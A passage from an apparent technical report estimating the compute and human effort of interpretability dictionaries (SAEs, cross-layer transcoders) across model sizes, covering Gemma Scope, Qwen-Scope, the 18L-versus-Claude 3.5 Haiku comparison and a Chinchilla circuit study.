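| 2B | Layer 12 | Residual stream | 33,000 to 524,000 (four sizes) | 8 billion |
| 2B | Layers 5, 12, 19 | Residual stream | 1 million | 16 billion |
| 9B | All 42 | All three | 16,000 | 4 billion |
| 9B | All 42 | All three | 131,000 | 8 billion |
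| 9B | Layer 20 | Residual stream | 33,000 to 524,000 (four sizes) | 8 billion |
| 9B | Layers 9, 20, 31 | Residual stream | 1 million | 16 billion |
| 27B | Layers 10, 22, 34 of 46 | Residual stream | 131,000 | 8 billion |

They also trained a few dictionaries on the chat-tuned version of the 9B model.

Lieberum and colleagues give only the total compute, but its division among the models can be estimated from the number of features, width and training tokens of each SAE. An SAE has about 2 × features × width parameters, where width is the length of the activation vector it reads. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one SAE takes about 12 × features × width × tokens operations. Adding up all the SAEs, with five sparsity levels for each, gives about 6 × 10²² operations. This is 19% of the roughly 3.1 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, which is close to the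 published figure.

The same rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the pretraining compute. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) reports that Google trained models of 2.6, 9.2 and 27.2 billion parameters, including embeddings, on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens, respectively.

| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOPs) | Estimated dictionary compute (FLOPs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 3.1 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²² | 45% |
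| 9B | 4.4 × 10²³ | 4.5 × 10²² | 10% |
| 27B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁰ | 0.04% |

The largest model received about 1.5% of the dictionary compute. The number of sparsity levels may have varied between models, but not by nearly enough to remove this imbalance. Anyone who used Gemma Scope to compare how well researchers could explain the 2B and 27B models would be comparing a thoroughly covered model with a barely covered one.

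Google probably had the resources to cover the 27B model too, but this would have added a lot of work. Training two all-layer sets of dictionaries, as for the 9B model, would have taken about 4 × 10²² operations, two-thirds of the estimate for the whole suite. The activations would have filled about 17 PiB, roughly as much as those of the two smaller models together. The training would still have used only about 2% as much compute as pretraining the 27B model. In this comparison, covering a larger model takes more compute but a smaller fraction of its pretraining compute, partly because the 27B dictionaries are assumed to have the same number of features and training tokens as the 9B ones. A larger model probably needs more features for equal accuracy, so these dictionaries would probably have reconstructed the 27B model's activations less accurately.

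Counts of operations leave out the cost of storage. Eight billion activations from one site in one layer of the 9B model take up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues nevertheless calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. Stored activations also let them retrain dictionaries with different settings. A group without that much disk space has to run the subject model again for each new batch of experiments.

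### Coverage in later suites

Google's next suite covered model sizes much more evenly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained SAEs at the same three sites, as well as transcoders, on every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features, at two sparsity levels. They added more settings in four layers of each model, including residual-stream SAEs with a million features. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). That is about five times as much data as for the first suite. Google did not publish the total compute or the number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot calculate the computing cost for each model, as they can for the first suite.

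CLTs, the tool that takes the most compute, are the exception to the even coverage. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter models, probably because of the compute required. With a fixed number of features per layer, the compute for training a CLT grows as the square of the number of layers, unless the software skips inactive features. They trained crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several layers at once, for every model size, but these cover only four layers.

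Even where suitable dictionaries exist for every model size, using them takes more computation on larger models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the transcoders for attribution graphs but warns that the computation can become very large, especially for bigger models, and suggests that users may prefer 16,000 features to 262,000. An analyst who follows this advice only for the large model will study it with a dictionary one-sixteenth the size of those used for the smaller models.

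Alibaba's Qwen team also covered every layer. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes residual-stream SAEs for seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. The team trained two sets per model, for a total of 544 dictionaries. Its account of the training omits the number of training tokens and the compute.

Google and the Qwen team used different rules to set dictionary size. Google gave every Gemma 3 model dictionaries with the same numbers of features, so the smaller models, which have narrower residual streams, got more features relative to their width. The Qwen team set the number of features to 16 times the width of the residual stream, which gives about 32,000 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 80,000 for a 27-billion-parameter one. Under this rule, a model with more parameters gets more features only if it is also wider. Two of the Qwen models, with 30 and 35 billion parameters,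 are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Their residual streams are the same width as the 1.7-billion-parameter model's, so the rule gives them dictionaries of the same size. The team added sets with about 128,000 features for these two models to capture finer distinctions.

Coverage is still uneven in projects with less computing power. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 14 GPUs to train SAEs on the chat-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models:

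| Model | Layers and sites | Features per dictionary | L0 | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Every layer, three sites | 16,000 and 65,000 | 80 and 160 | 5 billion |
| 4B | Every layer, three sites | 16,000 | 80 | 7 billion |
| 8B | Layers 0–8, residual stream | 65,000 | 160 | 9 billion |

That makes 336 dictionaries for the smallest model and nine for the largest. Counting operations as for Gemma Scope, the smallest model's dictionaries received about six times as much compute as the largest model's. He and colleagues mention the expense of training as a limitation and plan to cover the remaining layers. They have evaluated the dictionaries for the two smaller models but not yet those for the 8B model. No combination of dictionary size and L0 exists for all three models, so they cannot be compared at equal settings, even on the nine layers covered in all three.

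### Two estimates for cross-layer transcoders

The clearest published comparison of computing requirements across model sizes is in the appendix to the circuit-tracing paper. Ameisen and colleagues roughly estimated the compute needed to train one cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on each of two Gemma 2 models, as a guide for other groups. The estimates assume Nvidia H100 GPUs running at half their peak speed.

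A parameter count nearly reproduces both estimates. Each CLT feature has one list of encoder weights, as long as the residual stream is wide, and on average about L/2 equally long lists of decoder weights. With six operations per parameter per token, the training compute is

C ≈ 6 × features × width × (1 + L/2) × tokens

For the 2B model, the calculation is 6 × 2,000,000 × 2,304 × 14 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁰. For the 9B model, it is 6 × 5,000,000 × 3,584 × 22 × 3 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.1 × 10²¹. Both results are within 3% of the published estimates.

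| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million | 2.5 times |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 times |
| Width of residual stream | 2,304 | 3,584 | 1.56 times |
| 1 + L/2 | 14 | 22 | 1.57 times |
| Compute from the formula (FLOPs) | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 18 times |
| Published estimate (FLOPs) | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 18 times |
| H100 hours | 210 | 3,844 | 18 times |

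The analysts chose the values in the first two rows, which together raise the compute 7.5-fold. The next two rows are properties of the models and raise it 2.4-fold. With the same number of features and tokens for both models, the larger one would have needed only about 510 H100 hours.

The number of features was probably not a free choice, though. In both cases, it is about 33 times the product of the residual stream's width and the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues seem to have used a fixed ratio of features to activations, as the Qwen team did. If a larger model needs features in this proportion, the 2.5-fold increase in features should be attributed to model size, which then accounts for a factor of about 6, and only the 3-fold increase in tokens was a choice.

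The token increase is also steeper than other evidence suggests. Ameisen and colleagues increased training steps slightly more slowly than features for their own models, but slightly faster in their Gemma estimates, perhaps because of rounding. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge on GPT-4 grows as about the 0.65 power of the number of features. If CLTs behaved the same way, 2.5 times as many features would take 1.8 times as many tokens, and the total increase would be 11-fold instead of 18-fold.

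These estimates cover single runs and exclude failed attempts and the search for good settings. The formula also leaves out the compute for generating activations, which would add only about 1% for either model.

### Comparison with pretraining compute

The 9B model took about 14 times as much pretraining compute as the 2B model, and its CLT would take 18 times as much compute as the 2B model's CLT. CLT compute would therefore rise from 1.2% of pretraining compute to 1.6%. If interpretation compute grows as pretraining compute to the power β, these two points give β ≈ 1.09. Holding the number of tokens fixed lowers β to 0.68, and holding the number of features fixed as well lowers it to 0.34. None of these exponents describes the compute needed to reach a fixed score, since nobody has reported what reconstruction error or interpretability either CLT would reach. With only two models, the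 analysts' choices of token and feature counts determine whether interpretation compute appears to grow faster than pretraining compute.

The percentages depend just as much on how Google trained the models. The Gemma team trained the 2B and 9B models on more than 50 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. Training a 2B model on the optimal number would have taken less than a fiftieth of the compute, and training the same CLT would have taken over 60% of that smaller amount.

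The two smaller models were also trained on the output probabilities of a larger model, a method called distillation. The figures above leave out the compute used to run this larger model. *Gemma 2* implies that the 27B model was used to train the 9B model this way. If it was also used for the 2B model, counting the compute to run it would lower the CLT shares to about 0.3% for the 2B model and 0.8% for the 9B model. The exponent would rise from 1.09 to about 1.6, with no change in the models or the interpretability work.

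The compute needed to train a CLT depends on a model's shape as well as its size. The 27B model has three times as many parameters as the 9B model but only four more layers and a residual stream 29% wider, because much of the extra size is in the MLPs. The formula for CLT compute does not include MLP size. With features in the same proportion as before, and 3 to 4.2 billion tokens, a CLT for the 27B model would take about 1.4 to 2 × 10²² operations, or 0.6–0.9% of pretraining compute. The share would therefore rise from the 2B model to the 9B model, then fall for the 27B model. This is an extrapolation, and a CLT with so few features might well approximate the bigger MLPs less accurately.

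### Skipping inactive features

Only a few hundred of a CLT's millions of features are active on a typical token, yet the standard software multiplies by the weights of all of them. Sparse kernels, low-level routines that process only the active features, avoid most of this work. Ameisen and colleagues did not use sparse kernels but calculated that these could reduce CLT training compute by a factor of up to L/2, where L is the model's number of layers. The maximum reduction would be a factor of 13 for Gemma 2 2B and 21 for Gemma 2 9B.

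Sparse kernels would save more compute on deeper models. If they made the decoder's compute negligible, the number of layers would affect the formula only through the number of features. The increase from the 2B to the 9B model would fall from 18-fold to about 12-fold, and β from 1.09 to 0.93. Better software alone would then make the CLT's share of pretraining compute fall with model size instead of rising.

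This is an upper limit on the savings. The type of feature that Ameisen and colleagues used passes some training signal to inactive features, and they had not tested whether omitting that signal would do harm. A CLT also needs L times as much communication between processors as a set of single-layer transcoders, so communication could become the bottleneck.

McDougall and colleagues say that sparse kernels made the compute for Gemma Scope 2's multi-layer dictionaries grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than its square. They typically trained these dictionaries with a method that fixes the number of active features per batch, which suits sparse kernels, and converted them afterwards. They also shortened training by starting from finished single-layer dictionaries. Copying features from each layer produced many duplicates, so they left out features that closely matched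 ones already chosen from an earlier layer. A project that reports only the additional training will understate the compute a group starting from nothing would need to train multi-layer dictionaries.

### Routing activations to smaller dictionaries

Even with sparse kernels, an SAE's encoder uses a lot of compute because it has to compare every activation with every feature. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) reduces this compute by splitting the dictionary into smaller SAEs, called experts. A small routing network sends each activation to one expert, and only that expert's features can be active. Using N experts cuts the compute per activation about N-fold for the same total number of features, or allows N times as many features for the same compute.

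On one layer of GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute. With the same number of features, they did somewhat worse, partly because different experts learned the same feature. About 5–10% of Switch SAE features had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in TopK SAEs. Analysts may thus have to read the same feature several times, and this extra work would offset some of the saving in compute. Switch SAEs worked well on residual streams, including one layer of Gemma 2 2B, but less well on attention and MLP outputs.

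Researchers who use a tenfold compute saving to improve accuracy gain relatively little. On Gao and colleagues' compute curve for GPT-4, ten times as much compute removes only about 18% of the error above the floor. Switch SAEs are therefore more useful for reducing the compute needed to reach a modest accuracy target than for making very accurate dictionaries feasible.

### Low-precision training

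Researchers can also store numbers less precisely. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, 2026), a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire compared eleven combinations of precision on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Qwen2.5-3B. Reducing the precision of the optimizer state, the running averages the training algorithm keeps for every parameter, helped most. For a dictionary of 262,000 features, using 16 bits for the weights and 8 bits for the optimizer state cut peak memory from 49.6 to 22.5 gibibytes and made each training step 1.4 times as fast.

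chanind-goodfire also recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, which let a dictionary of 1,048,576 features fit on a single H100 along with the 2B model. This was a test of 200 steps, at 0.78 seconds per step of 4,096 tokens. At that speed, training on the 16 billion tokens that Google used for its million-feature Gemma 2 dictionaries would take about 35 days. A small group could now do this for one layer but not easily for 26. The quality tests only went up to 524,000 features, so it is unclear how good a million-feature dictionary trained this way would be.

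Dictionaries trained with an 8-bit optimizer state did about as well as full-precision ones on the usual benchmark of 113 classification tasks. But on the first token of a sequence, where Gemma's activations are unusually large, their reconstruction error was 23 times that of full-precision dictionaries. Both kinds had been trained without these tokens. A different rounding method reduced this factor to about two, with almost no loss of speed.

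Those classification scores also barely changed with compute, staying between 0.775 and 0.792 as chanind-goodfire varied the number of features 16-fold and the number of training tokens 8-fold. Two groups could use very different amounts of compute and get the same score, so equal scores on this benchmark are weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

Low precision leaves the number of arithmetic operations the same, and recomputation increases it, so a record in FLOPs will not show the saving from either. A record in GPU-hours will depend on the hardware.

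### Dictionaries at intervals

The simplest way to save compute is to train fewer dictionaries. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* reports circuits found with four residual-stream SAEs, placed about ten layers apart. An earlier method used three SAEs per layer, which would require 126 for Gemma 9B and 240 for an 80-layer Llama model. The researchers reasoned that everything the later layers need must pass through the residual stream, so SAEs at a few layers are enough to see which information the model carries forward.

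The researchers trained a mask that keeps as few features as possible while preserving performance on a task. One circuit recovered 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features. On a Python task, the model had to predict whether looking up a name in a dictionary would cause an error. The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated words. When the researchers made the name a value instead of a key, the model wrongly predicted that the lookup would succeed.

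This method uses fewer resources but explains less. It shows which information matters at each checkpoint, but not where or how the model computed it. If the model computes something early and needs it only at the end, that information appears in all four dictionaries. If an analyst uses this method for a large model and full coverage for a small one, the large model's circuit will be shorter partly because the method leaves out most of the steps.

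Circuit size can also mislead when researchers add error nodes. A worse dictionary leaves more of the computation to these nodes, so the circuit may need fewer features to reach the same performance. Spending less on dictionaries can therefore make a model look simpler. The circuits in the Gemma study didn't have this problem because they left out error nodes.

### Separating date from size

The effect of model size is hard to estimate from cost records because researchers tend to study larger models later, with cheaper and better methods. Google trained dictionaries on three layers of a 27B model in 2024 and on every layer of another 27B model in 2025. For the 2025 dictionaries, it also adopted Matryoshka training, which makes the first features in a dictionary useful by themselves and reduces feature absorption. A comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 3 27B would therefore reflect a year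 of progress in methods as well as the difference in size.

The bias could be large. Suppose that the compute needed for a given score grows as pretraining compute to the power 1.2. If the models studied grow 100-fold in pretraining compute while improved methods cut the compute needed for interpretation tenfold, the exponent estimated from the records will be 0.7. Interpretation will seem to need a shrinking amount of compute relative to pretraining, even though with any one method that share grows with model size. Both trends matter to a laboratory planning its budget, but only the exponent of 1.2 describes the effect of model size.

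Comparing model sizes within one suite removes most of this problem. The single-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 are the best public material for this, because Google trained them with the same method and the same numbers of features at all five sizes. Researchers would still have to account for the fact that larger models probably need more features. They would also need the missing figures for training compute to express the result per unit of compute.

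## One method on two models with unequal spending: an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on two Anthropic models of different sizes with largely the same method. One was a small research model with 18 layers, which they call 18L, and the other was Claude 3.5 Haiku. They spent much more on Haiku, which makes this the closest thing to a natural experiment on how unequal spending affects a comparison of model sizes. These are the figures for the largest CLT on each model:

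| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million | 3 |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion | 5.3 |
| Features × tokens | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 16 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% | 1.9 |
| L0 | 88 | 235 | 2.7 |

The number of features multiplied by the number of training tokens was about 16 times as large for Haiku's CLT as for 18L's. Haiku's CLT also had 2.7 times as many features active on each token, yet its error was nearly twice as high. It probably took more than 16 times as much compute to train, because CLT compute also grows with the width and depth of the subject model, which Anthropic has not published for Haiku. If Haiku were twice as wide and twice as deep as 18L, for example, its CLT would have taken about 60 times as much compute.

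Each row of the table is misleading by itself. The researchers chose both dictionary sizes, so the feature counts don't show that Haiku represents three times as many concepts. They also controlled L0 through the sparsity penalty, aiming for the low hundreds because early tests suggested that this gave readable graphs, so Haiku's higher L0 doesn't show that it uses more concepts at once. L0 also adds up the active features in all layers. 18L has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so its CLT had about five active features per layer. Haiku's CLT would have had the same number per layer if Haiku had about 45 layers.

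The CLTs reproduced 88.5% of the MLP outputs in the 18-layer model and 78.3% in Haiku. The difference looks much larger in the error row, where 11.5% and 21.7% could suggest that Haiku is about twice as hard to understand. Neither comparison accounts for the extra spending on Haiku.

### Correcting for the extra spending

For reconstruction error, the direction of the bias is clear. Let R(M, E) be the error on model M after effort E, with E₁ the effort spent on Haiku and E₂ the effort spent on 18L. The difference in error splits in the same way as a difference in scores:

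21.7 − 11.5 = [R(Haiku, E₁) − R(18L, E₁)] + [R(18L, E₁) − R(18L, E₂)]

On 18L, error fell as the CLT grew, so the right bracket should be negative, or zero if an even larger CLT would not have helped. The left bracket, the gap at equal effort, is then at least 10.2 percentage points and at most 21.7, because 18L's error cannot fall below zero.

The largest 18L CLT can be compared more directly with a smaller Haiku CLT that also has 10 million features. Ameisen and colleagues trained Haiku CLTs of several sizes, and error and L0 both fell as the CLTs grew. The 10-million-feature version should therefore have had a higher error and L0 than the largest Haiku CLT, which had 21.7% and 235. Training steps grew slightly more slowly than features, so the smaller CLT was probably trained on 5 or 6 billion tokens. That is about twice as many as the largest 18L CLT, but its error was at least 1.9 times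 as high.

This is fairly good evidence that CLTs reconstruct Haiku less accurately than 18L for the same number of features and tokens. It also fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models need more features to reach the same error. Anthropic has not published the pretraining compute of either model, so it is unknown whether Haiku would still do worse if each CLT received the same share of its model's pretraining compute. Haiku's CLT may have received a smaller share than 18L's, even though it received much more compute in total.

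### Other differences between the two models

The gap in error could also have causes other than model size. Anthropic trained 18L and its CLT only on pretraining text. But it fine-tuned Haiku after pretraining, and trained Haiku's CLT on a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning data. Haiku's CLT therefore had to cover a wider range of text, as well as behaviour that 18L had never learned. To attribute the gap to size, researchers would have to compare 18L with Haiku as it was before fine-tuning, or fine-tune 18L in the same way, and measure both errors on the same text.

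They would also have to equalize L0. Ameisen and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty constant for all CLTs on 18L but raised it with CLT size on Haiku, because L0 would otherwise have increased. On 18L, a larger CLT lowered error at roughly the same L0. On Haiku, part of the benefit went into lowering L0, so error improved less than it would have at a constant L0. The slopes of the two effort curves are therefore not comparable. In a better experiment, researchers would train several CLTs of each size with different penalties, then compare errors at the same L0. They would have to decide whether to match L0 for the whole model or for each layer.

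Width and depth are part of a model's size, so there is no reason to equalize them, but readers need to know them. Haiku's width multiplied by its number of layers seems likely to be more than three times 18L's, since Haiku is a commercial model and 18L is a small research model. If so, Haiku's CLT had fewer features relative to the activity it had to reproduce.

Layer design can matter too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that Gemma 3 applies an extra normalization step after each MLP. Partly for this reason, replacing MLPs with transcoders at similar L0 changed Gemma 3's predictions more than those of Llama and Qwen models. Someone comparing two models could mistake such a difference for an effect of size.

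Outsiders cannot run the better experiment on 18L or Haiku, because neither model's weights are public, but they could run it on open models. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, one public library for attribution graphs supports Gemma 2 2B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3 4B. The library first supported simpler transcoders and later added CLTs. These models come from three developers, so a series of sizes from a single developer would be a better choice.

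### What changes as a CLT grows

Within each model, larger CLTs did better on both of Ameisen and colleagues' automated tests of interpretability. In the first, Claude sees text examples for two randomly chosen features, then guesses which of the two a further set of examples activates. In the second, Claude sees two prompts that differ in one key respect and examples for a feature that is active on only one of them, then guesses which prompt it is. The larger CLTs also trained for longer, so the improvement reflects both more features and more training.

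If Haiku's largest CLT scored higher than 18L's on these tests, the extra spending alone could explain the difference. The reconstruction error result is more informative because Haiku's CLT did worse despite the extra spending.

The first test may also become easier as features become narrower, since two random narrow features are unlikely to have much in common. Features do become narrower in larger CLTs. Of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", one feature of the 300,000-feature CLT was active on six. In the 30-million-feature CLT, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one. A larger CLT can therefore improve the automated score while adding to the human time that Haiku's graphs require, because the analyst has to find and group more features to describe the same behaviour.

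Faithfulness to perturbations changed in the opposite direction. Ameisen and colleagues altered activity at one token position, both in the real model and in the CLT-based substitute they use for attribution graphs, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. In tests on 18L, the largest CLTs matched the direction of the effects slightly less well than smaller ones. Errors in the strength of the effects could become very large, and were also worse for larger CLTs. The researchers suspect these errors arise because the substitute holds the model's normalization steps fixed.

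S(M, E) therefore has a different shape for each score. If the trend on 18L also holds for Haiku, Haiku's larger dictionary would give it an advantage on reconstruction and the automated ratings and a disadvantage on faithfulness, so researchers have to choose a score before they can say which way unequal spending biases the comparison. A medium-sized dictionary may also predict the effects of interventions best, even when researchers have enough compute to train a larger one.

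Ameisen and colleagues provide data on how completeness varies with analyst effort for a prompt about an acronym. They pruned the same attribution graph to four sizes and calculated the completeness score for each, which is roughly the share of the influence on important nodes that comes from nodes kept in the graph.

| Nodes left to read | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
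| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Reading about four times as many nodes as the default raises completeness by only 0.17. Haiku's cross-layer transcoder has 2.7 times as many active features per token as the 18-layer model's, so its unpruned graph has roughly proportionally more features for a prompt of the same length. An analyst who reads a fixed number of nodes will probably cover less of the computation in Haiku.

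### Richer features in Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues remark that Haiku's features represent abstractions "in many cases richer" than those in 18L, and that this fits Haiku's greater capabilities. They show 50 randomly sampled features from each model, but the remark is an impression rather than a measurement. It is compatible with Haiku's higher reconstruction error, since the CLT may capture more interesting concepts in Haiku while missing a larger share of the model's activity.

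Part of the difference could come from spending. A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts, and training on fine-tuning data lets it learn features for situations that 18L never encountered. Dictionary size is less likely to explain the more abstract features, since larger CLTs tended to have narrower features. The researchers also mention that circuits shared between languages are more common in Haiku than in a smaller model. That looks more like a difference between the models themselves, though a comparison with equal dictionaries would be more convincing.

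Addition would be a good test case, because researchers can check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of features in both models, including some that respond to the numbers' last digits and others that respond to the approximate size of the sum. The features were less precise in 18L, and the researchers suggest this may explain why it answered 98.6% of the sums correctly while Haiku answered all of them. But the imprecision could also come from the CLT, since 18L's largest one had only a third as many features as Haiku's, and a smaller CLT may merge several precise features into a vaguer one. Examining the same sums with the 10-million-feature Haiku CLT would help show whether the imprecision comes from the model or the CLT.

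Ameisen and colleagues used Haiku for their main example of addition because its patterns were clearer, even though its overall reconstruction error was higher than the 18-layer model's. Average error over general text is therefore a poor guide to how well researchers can explain a particular behaviour.

### Comparing transcoder types at equal cost

Ameisen and colleagues also compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on the same model, this time accounting for compute. Each PLT feature contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer. In 18L, a CLT feature has about nine times as many decoder weights as a PLT feature, so with equal numbers of features and tokens the CLT takes about five times as much compute to train.

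The researchers compared CLTs and PLTs trained with the same amount of compute. CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute, but CLTs make up for this by needing far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. The comparison did not use sparse kernels, which would save more compute for CLTs than for PLTs. The researchers conclude that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently as PLTs, and probably more so.

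This is a good way to compare methods because both are tested on the same subject model with the same training compute, and the main remaining bias is against the method that performed better. Comparing two model sizes would require the same information, with performance plotted against compute for each model.

CLTs may not have this advantage on every kind of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trained CLTs and PLTs with the same sparsity on the image model ViT-B/32. The model's accuracy was very similar whether CLTs or PLTs replaced its MLPs. If both had the same number of features, PLTs would have needed less compute to get this result.

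The graph scores that Ameisen and colleagues give for the two types compare equal numbers of features, not equal costs. Both scores measure how much of an attribution graph's influence comes from features instead of error nodes. The completeness score looks at one step at a time, and gives partial credit if features account for only some of a node's input. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through any error node. For one example prompt, 18L's 10-million-feature dictionaries scored as follows:

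| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts and found that switching from PLTs to CLTs brought the biggest improvement of any change in method. With the compute used for the CLT, however, they could have trained PLTs with about 50 million features on the same number of tokens, or about 22 million if training tokens have to grow in proportion to features. Adding features brought "large but diminishing returns", so PLTs trained with as much compute as the CLT would probably have scored higher than 0.37.

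The gap in the replacement score is much larger than the gap in completeness mainly because CLT graphs have shorter paths. On a different example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. If CLT features account for 80% of the influence at each step, they account for 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60 of the influence over the whole path. For PLTs, 78% at each step gives 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. Both results are close to the published replacement scores.

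Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may leave out real steps. On a prompt about capitals, the PLT graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer, removing a lot of repetition. But the PLT graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the CLT graph did not show this interaction. If the real model uses this interaction, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model that computes a logical formula through a known series of steps. The CLT reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced the series with several one-step circuits, an error that a high replacement score would not reveal.

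Path length also affects comparisons between model sizes. If features account for 90% of the influence at each step, the replacement score is 0.73 for a three-step path and 0.53 for a six-step path. A deeper model that uses more steps will get a lower score, even if its dictionary is just as accurate at each step. A CLT can hide this disadvantage by skipping steps, and there are more steps to skip in a deeper model.

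L0 can also distort the replacement score. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four rules for deciding which transcoder features are active, using the same 100 prompts. The JumpReLU rule, which Ameisen and colleagues also used, had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score. The paper attributes the high score to JumpReLU's 452 active features per token, compared with 289 to 360 for the other rules, because more active features provide more paths around the error nodes. At their published settings, Haiku's CLT has 235 active features per token and 18L's has 88, so Haiku's would have the same kind of advantage.

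## Case reports: how many human hours circuit studies take

Someone has to read a dictionary's features and work out how they interact before the dictionary explains anything. Researchers rarely record how long this takes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes earlier circuit analysis as typically needing substantial time and several researchers, who look for patterns in large volumes of experimental results, form hypotheses and test them on new prompts. Remarks in a few papers and two timed exercises give more specific information.

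### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

Early circuit studies mostly used small models. One of the best known used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to study how a model picks out the indirect object of a sentence. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. They studied how it answers multiple-choice exam questions, focusing on how it gets from the right answer to the right letter rather than how it determines which answer is right.

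Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, the researchers could calculate how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter without rerunning the model each time. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the positive contributions. The researchers then replaced the activity of all 45 with activity from a prompt that had a different correct letter. Chinchilla mostly switched to that letter, which confirmed that these components matter. Because the calculation handles all components at once, a model with ten times as many would take more computing but not much more of an analyst's time.

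Working out what the components do was harder. By looking at where the heads attend, the researchers sorted them into four rough groups. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer and raise its probability. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query vector with key vectors. For these heads, the researchers could compress the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that the three dimensions represented an item's position in a list, such as "second item", and tested the guess by changing the prompts:

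| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D | The compressed heads recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 in place of letters | Chinchilla did poorly, and the heads seemed not to contribute |

The heads therefore seem to use both a general feature for list position and something specific to the letters A to D. The researchers call this explanation partial. They also could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and they did only a preliminary study of the earlier parts of the circuit.

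The explanation of Chinchilla turned out to be partial because it was tested on unusual prompts. Some of the accepted explanations of small models might also fail such tests, so the result isn't good evidence that a 70-billion-parameter model is harder to understand than GPT-2. Lieberum and colleagues point out that earlier studies identified which components matter and how information flows between them, but usually paid less attention to what the information is. If they had stopped their own analysis after sorting the heads into groups, Chinchilla would have looked about as well understood as the smaller models.

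The researchers describe manual circuit analysis as "very labor intensive" but give no hours. According to their contribution statement, one of the paper's seven authors did most of the experimental work. Two wrote the first version of the software, for small models, and a third then redesigned it extensively to work on large ones. Some of the human work therefore grew with model size, but this was engineering that a team does once and can reuse for later studies.

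No one could compare effort across model sizes on the same task, because the smaller Chinchilla models cannot do it. The researchers scored models of three sizes both by the letter each model chose and by the answer text to which it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Model | Letter | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

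The 7B model has a little of the knowledge but cannot match an answer to its letter. On an artificial task that required no knowledge, only picking the option identical to a given word, the 70B model was again the only one to beat chance. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently difficult. If they are right, someone could train a small model on more such questions, then time analysts as they study it and the 70B model. The small model might solve the task differently, but the analysts would at least be explaining the same behaviour.

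### Hours per prompt on Claude 3.5 Haiku

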